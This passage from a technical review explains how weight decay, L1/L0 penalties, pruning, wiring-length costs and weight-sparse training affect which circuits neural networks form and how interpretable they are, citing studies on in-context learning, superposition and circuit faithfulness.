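- Simple linear classifiers could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the models' activations.
- The gap between validation and training loss shrank.

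The last result qualifies the claim that weight decay has no regularising effect in single-pass training. Models trained with weaker decay retained more of their training text, even at 20 training tokens per weight, where presumably little of that text was repeated.

The reason plasticity improved is much less certain. Han and colleagues suggest that low rank keeps attention from fitting noise, and that fine-tuning is easier when information is already easy to read out from the model's representations. The accuracy of the linear classifiers did correlate strongly with performance after fine-tuning, but weight decay changed both, so they could rise together even if neither affected the other. The collapse of the Llama-2 models under very strong decay also suggests that low rank is not always beneficial. Testing these explanations would require changing the rank or the representations without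 changing weight decay, and then fine-tuning.

### In-context learning

Ranks and classifier accuracies describe a whole layer and do not identify the circuit that produces a behaviour. The clearest evidence that weight decay affects a known kind of circuit comes from in-context learning in smaller transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. It often relies partly on an induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it.

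In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task they could solve in two ways. (This is a different group from the Singh and colleagues who trained networks on a grokked teacher.) Each prompt contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. The prompt always included examples of the right character, so the network could copy their label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead. To find out which strategy a network used, the researchers gave the characters new labels at test time, which made memorised labels useless.

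The 12-layer networks first learned to use the prompt, then gradually lost this ability as training continued, even though their training loss kept falling. This is roughly the opposite of grokking, since the more general solution comes first and memorisation later replaces it. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million steps.

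An L2 penalty stopped the decline for as long as they trained. They conclude that in-context learning requires a smaller norm than memorising the labels. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the effect of the penalty and did not measure the norm of either circuit. Two other results support it. The decline was slower when there were more characters to memorise, as we would expect if each stored label requires additional weight. Weight decay on the layers that process each item separately, where earlier work had located stored facts, also reduced the decline, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not.

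The penalty had to be moderate, because in-context learning faded again when the penalty was too strong, and memorisation did not replace it. Networks that kept in-context learning memorised few labels or none, but a useful language model needs both abilities.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the circuits themselves. They trained two-layer, attention-only networks on 12,800 characters. In-context learning again faded, this time replaced by a hybrid strategy that combines memorised labels with copying from the prompt. For example, if the network has learned that a character has label 24, it copies 24 from anywhere in the prompt, even when 24 is attached to the wrong character. The network chose correctly between the two labels in the prompt 98.7% of the time, but it was almost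 always wrong when the correct label was missing from the prompt.

The two strategies share much of their circuitry. The induction heads in the second layer stayed nearly the same throughout the switch, while the heads in the first layer changed what they attended to. Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, which barely changed the behaviour of versions from after the initial phase of learning. In-context learning developed faster when the hybrid strategy was available. This complicates the toy model of circuit efficiency, which treats competing circuits as separate and adds up their squared norms. If two strategies use the same heads, a penalty on those heads does not favour either one.

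Besides weight decay, changing the prompts can also preserve in-context learning. In the follow-up, it lasted when the prompt included the exact image to be labelled instead of another drawing of the same character. An exact match is easier to find, which removes the hybrid's small advantage in loss. The same change worked in a 12-layer network, at least for the length of the run. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) similarly explains the decline as a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity, and finds the decline even in networks that never form induction heads. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reproduces the decline in another artificial task, but *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning* gives examples where in-context learning lasts or coexists with memorisation, even though both could perform equally well.

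There is very little direct evidence that weight decay selects circuits in large language models. The language-model experiments above measured losses, ranks and classifier accuracy, but none identified two competing circuits and tracked which one the model ended up using. Singh, Chan and colleagues say the absence of large language models from their experiments is perhaps the most significant limitation of their work. They speculate that the late benefit of weight decay in Chinchilla's training might come from preserving in-context learning. D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced a similar benefit in GPT-2 by adjusting only the learning rate, so preserved in-context learning is not needed to explain the benefit, though they did not test in-context learning separately.

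## Kinds of sparsity and how training imposes them

Weight decay makes networks sparse only as a side effect, and at the usual strengths this effect is often weak. Other training methods aim at sparsity directly. Their influence on circuits depends on what becomes sparse, since the word covers four different properties:

- Weights are sparse if most of them are zero.
- Activations are sparse if most neurons are silent on any one input. Different inputs can still use different neurons.
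- Connections between features are sparse if most features in one layer have no effect on most features in the next. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve, whether or not it has a neuron of its own.
- Expert use is sparse if the neurons form blocks, called experts, and each input passes through only a few of them. A small component called a router picks the blocks.

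A network can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a network might receive two numbers, a and b, and a command to copy or swap them. A router sends copy commands to one block of two neurons and swap commands to another. In each block, one neuron computes a + b and the other computes a − b, with no activation function. Half the sum of their outputs is a and half the difference is b, so the output weights can return the numbers in either order.

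Expert use is sparse here, because each input passes through only one of the two blocks. Connections between features are sparse too, because each output depends on only one of the two numbers. But all eight weights in each block are nonzero, and the input (3, 0) activates both neurons in its block. If one neuron stored a and the other stored b, the outputs would be the same, but half the weights would be zero and the input (3, 0) would activate only one neuron.

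Dense weights can therefore hide sparse connections between features. Sparse weights guarantee sparse connections between neurons, but these are connections between features only if each neuron represents one feature.

### Superposition

A single neuron often represents several unrelated features. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then reconstruct x as max(0, Wᵀh + b). One network had five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions in which to store them. When all the features were usually active, it stored the two most important in one dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs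 of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring features in the pentagon point 72° apart. Suppose each feature's vector has length 1, and ignore the bias. If one feature is active with value 1, the network's output before the activation function is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The activation function removes the negative values, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with value 1, the output is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. These errors are large, but such inputs are uncommon when features are rare. If two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, both are active on only 1%.

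*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as having far more neurons than active features, but far fewer than the total number of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) estimates that a layer of d neurons can store and compute with roughly d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 neurons, that is about a million features.

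Sparse activations alone do not prevent superposition. Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, each present in one input out of a thousand. It is inactive on about 99% of inputs, but when it fires we can't tell which feature is present. Rare features make such sharing more likely. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was active 30% of the time, every neuron responded to one feature. At 10%, a few neurons responded to several, and at 0.1% all of them responded to many.

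*Toy Models of Superposition* found that an L1 penalty on the activations removed superposition from its toy models but raised the loss. The paper interprets the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance, so the neurons become readable partly because the network represents fewer features. It expects the increase in loss to be large in language models, which have many rare features.

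### L1 penalties and L0 gates

The simplest way to get sparse weights is an L1 penalty, but it also shrinks the weights that remain. Its slope is the same for a weight of 100 as for a weight of 0.1, so it keeps pulling on weights that the network needs. An L0 penalty charges a fixed amount λ for each nonzero weight, whatever its size, so it gives no reason to shrink a weight that stays. Adding L0 to the earlier single-weight comparison, with the loss ½(w − s)² and λ = 0.5, gives these best values:

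| Best weight without a penalty (s) | With L2 | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

An L1 penalty can also remove whole neurons. Nurisso and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a small breast cancer dataset. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, a penalty they had designed to disconnect neurons removed about 18. L1 performed similarly, while L2 left all 20 active. This is compatible with the result that an L2 penalty can switch off neurons, because that result describes the minimum of the penalised loss, which a given training run may not reach. Nurisso and colleagues also proved that gradient flow cannot revive a neuron once all its input and output weights are zero, because its gradients are then zero too. Removing a neuron early can therefore rule out circuits that would have needed it later.

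The difficulty with L0 is that, like the rank of a matrix, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by multiplying each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1. At each training step, the gate gets its value as follows:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that training can shift up or down.
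2. Stretch the range so that it runs from, say, −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

The last step makes exact zeros possible. In one setting that Louizos and colleagues illustrate, a gate starts out at exactly 0 about 23% of the time and at exactly 1 another 23%. The penalty is λ times the expected number of nonzero gates. This number changes smoothly as training shifts the gates' distributions, so gradient descent can reduce it. After training, the method replaces each random gate with a fixed value, which is exactly 0 for the weights it removes.

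One gate can also control all the weights of a neuron, which is how Louizos and colleagues ran their experiments. Removing whole neurons saves computing time, which zeroing scattered weights usually doesn't do. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies these gates to networks that model how materials deform, because too many active weights make the learned material law hard to interpret. It uses random gates only for the first step of training and fixed ones after that.

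### Pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning usually removes weights after training. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones, on the assumption that they matter least. By 2018, pruning could remove over 90% of a network's weights without harming accuracy, but the sparse networks that remained learned poorly when researchers trained them from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the new random starting weights were to blame. They tested this with the following procedure:

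1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the smallest remaining weights, such as 20%.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" pruned a network of 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Test accuracy was highest with 13.5% left, over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level with 3.6% left. With new random starting weights, the 21% subnetwork took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

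Frankle and Carbin concluded that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork, or winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for no more steps than the full network. They also conjectured that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork within the dense network. If so, the random initial weights would help determine which circuit forms, but they did not test this.

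The procedure fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used it to prune ResNet-50, an image classifier. The pruned network was 73.7% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 73.1% for a random subnetwork and about 76% for the full network.

They traced the failure to the random order of the training examples. To measure its effect, they trained two copies of a network from the same weights on differently ordered data, then mixed the copies' final weights in various proportions. If the mixtures made no more errors than the copies, the order had not affected which region of solutions training reached. Pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test.

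Full networks passed the test only after some training. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed 3% of its training run, and ResNet-50 needed 20%. When Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, the subnetworks passed the test and matched the full network at sparsities where random subnetworks could not. So in larger networks, a winning ticket depends on what the network has already learned as well as on its starting weights.

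Lottery tickets remain an impractical way to train sparse networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that finding one usually requires training the full network first, that the procedure is very sensitive to training settings, and that the sparsity may bring little benefit on current hardware. It quotes Frankle as saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area, though the lottery ticket paper had lessons for how to do science.

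The tickets are more useful as evidence about circuits. Minegishi and colleagues compared tickets from different points in training on modular addition. Tickets taken before the network generalised did not fully generalise themselves. With tickets taken afterwards, wave-like weights characteristic of the trigonometric rule developed by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. The set of connections that pruning would keep also changed fastest as test accuracy rose. Magnitude pruning here seems to preserve a circuit that training had already found, but it does not explain how training found it.

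### Penalties on wiring length

An L1 or L2 penalty doesn't change if we rearrange the neurons within a layer, so neither encourages the parts of a circuit to sit together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, add such pressure with a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They assign each neuron a position in space and penalise

λ Σ d|w|,

where d is the length of the connection and w its weight. If all connections had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections still in place, so every 200 steps the method also swaps neurons within a layer wherever a swap shortens the wiring. The swaps don't change the network's output.

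On a regression task with two independent parts, the trained network split into two modules that are visible when its weights are drawn. A network trained with only an L1 penalty was sparse but did not split cleanly into modules, and its test loss was higher. For addition modulo 59, the method produced three modules. Two of them place the numbers on circles, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, but here the circles line up with individual neurons, so they are visible without further analysis. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters that correct one another's errors.

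Performance usually fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, although the error on one formula rose more than tenfold. The networks were tiny, and each experiment ran on a laptop processor within two hours.

Later work confirms that the penalty itself matters. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising as a distance-based penalty got stronger, but in networks without that penalty it peaked at weaker regularisation. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) argues that building brain-like wiring into a network by hand only adds a constraint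 unless wiring is also penalised.

### Energy costs and independent factors

Short wires group neurons into modules, but a neuron in a module can still mix several variables. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows how two properties of biological neurons can discourage mixing. Their firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. The counterparts in artificial networks are ReLU units and a penalty on squared activations. These are combined with weight decay, because otherwise the network could lower the activation penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its weights to compensate.

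Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each range from −1 to 1. One pair of neurons could carry e₁ and e₂ separately. Another pair could carry the mixtures 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, which contain the same information and have the same total variance. To avoid negative values, each neuron must add a constant baseline, which is 1 for each separate neuron and 1.4 for each mixed neuron. The squared baselines total 2 for the separate pair and 3.92 for the mixed pair, so separating the factors uses less energy.

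When Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on six independent factors, the neurons separated the factors only when all the constraints were present. Penalties that only made activity sparse did not separate them. With nonlinear data, deeper networks separated the factors only in their later layers.

Whittington and colleagues have since corrected one of their theorems, which now applies only to neurons whose activity is a linear function of the factors. Their counterexample uses two ReLU neurons for each mixture, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. This removes the need for baselines and uses half the energy of the best linear solution. It works equally well for unmixed factors, so minimising energy no longer favours separation in this example. The evidence that it favours separation in nonlinear networks is experimental.

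Whether neurons separate two factors also depends on the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that a mixed neuron needs a high baseline only if both factors can reach their extremes at the same time. If they never do, mixing can incur a smaller penalty. In one of their datasets, removing a single extreme point switched the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. In nonlinear networks, removing extreme combinations of the factors caused much more mixing than removing data from the middle. In their linear theory, the strength of the weight penalty does not affect the outcome, so we should not expect a stronger penalty to separate factors when mixing is the better solution for the data.

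### Activation functions and experts

Another way to discourage features from sharing neurons is to make the neurons in a layer compete. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) replaces a language model's activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value, computed across the layer. Large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU also shrinks a feature spread over many neurons more than one concentrated in a single neuron, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

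"Softmax Linear Units" reports that using the SoLU activation function raised the share of neurons with an apparent meaning from about 35% to 60%, with little effect on performance. However, maintaining performance required an extra normalisation layer after SoLU, and this layer can scale faint, spread-out features back up. The researchers suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others more deeply.

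Mixtures of experts use a router to avoid computing most of their neurons. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition. In an ordinary network, a neuron takes the same amount of computation whether or not it fires, so sharing it between rare features saves computation. If a model computed only the neurons that fire, it could give each feature its own neuron without extra computation. Real mixtures of experts only partly meet this condition, because they switch neurons on in whole blocks and compute every neuron in a chosen block, even those that stay silent. The prediction is plausible, but it came from this argument about computation and not from examining the insides of such models.

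### Readability, generalisation and rare examples

Sparser weights don't necessarily make neurons easier to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 and counted the units that matched a concept people recognise, such as an object or a texture. The count stayed about the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights, then fell along with accuracy. The stable count makes sense if magnitude pruning mostly preserves what the network has already learned. The count covers only single units, so the connections between them may still have become easier to trace.

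The effect on generalisation is mixed as well. Frankle and Carbin's tickets generalised slightly better than the full network. Nearly all of them fitted the training data perfectly by the end of training, yet their test accuracy was up to 0.35 points higher. But He, Xie and colleagues found in *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) that moderate pruning can make overfitting worse. As they removed more weights from networks trained with some wrong labels, test accuracy fell, then rose, then fell again when too little of the network remained.

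Average accuracy can also hide what pruning removes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues trained many pruned and unpruned image classifiers and looked for images where the two groups' most common answers differed. Pruning barely changed overall accuracy, but the losses fell disproportionately on a small set of images, many of them atypical, badly labelled or hard even for people to classify. Some classes also lost much more accuracy than others.

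This result fits the earlier finding that networks can store exceptions in neurons separate from those that compute the general rule, though Hooker and colleagues compared predictions and did not trace circuits. The result also matters to anyone who prunes a network to make it easier to study, because the pruned network can match the original on nearly every test image and still lack the mechanisms the original uses for unusual ones.

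## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

Removing weights from a trained network mostly preserves the mechanisms it has already learned. Sparsity has to be imposed during training to influence which mechanisms form. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. They wanted circuits small enough for a person to follow from input to output, even though getting them took much more computation.

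### Keeping only the largest weights

The models have a design close to GPT-2's, most of them with eight layers. They learned from Python code that larger language models had written. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights with AdamW, as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights kept is the same in every matrix. It starts at 100% and falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. But a neuron cannot recover once all its weights are zero. Gao and colleagues therefore try to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, though many neurons still stop working.

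This method fixes L0 at an exact value. Gao and colleagues compared it with the random gates of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language task, where the gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

Sparse weights should make concepts easier to locate. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. A neuron with few nonzero weights can use only a few channels. Spreading a concept over many channels or neurons would use up scarce connections, so each concept should end up in only a few places. The models' activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero. Some activation sparsity gave a better combination of loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

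### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives every node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. Like an L0 penalty, this on-off rule has no slope, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept.

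Removed nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data, a procedure called mean ablation. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing only their few nodes severely damaged the full model's performance.

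Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from measuring circuit size in edges. The search removes only nodes, so every nonzero weight between two kept nodes counts as an edge. If ten kept neurons read from ten kept channels, a dense model has 100 edges there, while a sparse model may have only a handful. But a later replication that counted nodes also found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of its tasks, so counting edges probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

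Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss on Python code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss, since training had more places to put those weights and each neuron had fewer of them. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

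Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once, and they can rarely skip a block because the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so we shouldn't expect anyone to train a leading language model this way.

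### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and does the task almost perfectly. It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The last token's query is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote.
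3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the last token. A positive value favours a closing double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. But only some of the circuit's nodes keep exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

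A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Every opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a single channel as a measure of nesting depth. A second head makes the model output two closing brackets if this measure exceeds a threshold.

Using an average instead of a count makes one opening bracket in 10 tokens equivalent to two in 20, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and both were correct. The long list also caused errors in the full, unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability.

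These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because they concern inputs outside the data used to find the circuit. The dense models' failure suggests that they average in a similar way, but it does not show that they have the same circuit, since many arrangements of weights could produce the same average.

The researchers chose circuits to examine because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. For the bracket circuit, they also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, so it would probably be hard to find without data from the task. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

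### Do pruned circuits match the full model?

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not be what the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with one it takes on other inputs. In early experiments, this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

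In February 2026, a replication by Drori found more serious problems. As the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) summarises it, the circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Drori trained sparse and dense models on short stories and used three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
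- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark

Sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

The replication then used the same pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer a probability of over 95%. The real pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10, for a similar loss, but a sound method should not find any small circuit for something the model doesn't do.

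Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit, where it worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except on names. Other nodes changed meaning after pruning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

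Pruned circuits could also fail on inputs that the full model handled well. In the task with two names, the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit can succeed on these examples by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's, but only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed on almost every same-gender prompt.

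Normalisation layers may be one source of the problem. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation layer then scales up what remains. A few nodes that contribute slightly to the right answer can therefore look sufficient on their own. Fixing the scale at its full-model value made the circuits much larger. It also improved their performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model, but worsened it in a smaller one.

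These results show a flaw in the pruning method rather than in sparse training. Most of them come from setting removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used. With mean ablation, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes, though those circuits may have been more faithful. The predictions about the full model drawn from the bracket circuit were still correct. The sixteenfold difference in size is less certain because it depends on pruning both kinds of model, and nobody yet knows whether it would hold under a more faithful method.

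Removing all the nodes outside a circuit at once can hide their importance, because their effects can cancel. If two of them add 5 and −5 to the same logit, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the logit by 5. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find sets whose effects cancel. Researchers who work on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts have therefore proposed removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or having an adversary choose the most damaging subset. A faithful circuit should give nearly the same answers each time. The adversary has to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on each input.

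### Explaining single weights

Another way around the problem is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from four models, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote short Python functions to describe when each weight matters. A function might pick out numbers, or words that follow an opening quote.

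They tested each function by restoring the weight only where the function applied. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The function also could not apply to more than half of the text. The table shows the share of weights that passed when the test used the original text, a new sample of text, and ten new samples with a stricter statistical standard:

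| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two short-story models provide the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The gap between them grows from less than twofold to more than sixfold under the strictest test. The sparse model also has only about one-fiftieth as many nonzero weights to explain. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' weights with a large effect on the loss passed the strictest test.

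This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, and it doesn't depend on the faulty pruning method. But most of the weights still have no reliable short description, and the descriptions that do exist cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or how it interacts with other weights.

### Shrinking circuits after training

Because sparse training is so expensive, other researchers start with a finished dense model. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model so that one chosen behaviour depends on fewer connections. The nodes here are coarser than in the sparse models, since each attention head or MLP layer (a layer of neurons that processes each token separately) counts as one. Each round has four steps:

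1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%. These connections now carry activations from a matching prompt with a different right answer.
3. Train a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, until the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's outputs.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

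Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one the best standard search found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights rather than from a better search. Some circuits were small enough to test every possible subset of their connections, and in 11 of 19 such circuits, no connection could be removed.

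The adapter makes it harder to say which model the circuit describes, because it learns to match the original outputs without having to preserve the original mechanism. Researchers had already mapped by hand a circuit that GPT-2 uses to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The condensed circuit kept 24 attention heads, 17 of them with known roles in the hand-mapped circuit. A standard search with matched accuracy kept 61 heads, including 36 without known roles. The condensed circuit therefore seems to use part of the original mechanism, though it does not reconstruct all of it.

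If a small adapter can move a behaviour into a circuit several times smaller with little loss of accuracy, then ordinary training produced a much larger circuit than the behaviour needed. A related method makes attention sparse after training without targeting any particular behaviour. Senthil Kumar reports that Draye and colleagues (2025) used this method to get circuits with up to 97 times fewer edges.

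Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each dense weight matrix W in a model as a product AB of two sparse matrices. A dense matrix can be the product of two matrices with far fewer nonzero entries. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of ones has 10,000 nonzero entries, but it is the product of a column and a row with 100 ones each. The single unit between them adds up all the inputs and sends the total to every output. The general method uses many such units, each with relatively few connections, and researchers can remove them one at a time to find circuits.

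Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix with sparse factors in models with up to 27 billion weights. The resulting circuits needed fewer edges than circuits built with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges than the sparse ones, so the advantage came from sparsity rather than from splitting the matrix.

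They also compared the method directly with sparse training, replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Both models had about 27 million nonzero weights in these layers:

| Method | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then fine-tuned | 21 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

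On two of four tasks, the circuits from the fine-tuned factors and from sparse training were about equally good. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt its performance or even improved it, so those circuits failed the test of necessity. The factors also take less compute, because they start from a model that someone else has already trained. However, the comparison covers only mild sparsity. About 32% of the weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, and Yan and colleagues did not make the activations sparse.

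### Interference weights

A dense model's connections are hard to read partly because many of them share the same channels. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, which has 4,096 possible tokens but only 256 residual channels. The direct connection from an input token to an output token is the dot product of two 256-number vectors, one for each token. With so few channels, the vectors cannot all be independent, so some tokens get strong connections that serve no purpose.

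The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it raises the loss. Other connections usually outweigh it, so the harm is small. The researchers use the term "interference weights" for connections like this, which link interpretable parts of the model but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

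They rewrote the whole model as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and measured how effective and how helpful each one was. A connection is effective if removing it changes the model's predictions, and helpful if removing it raises the loss. The size of a connection was a poor guide to either property. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The vast majority of the most effective connections were helpful.

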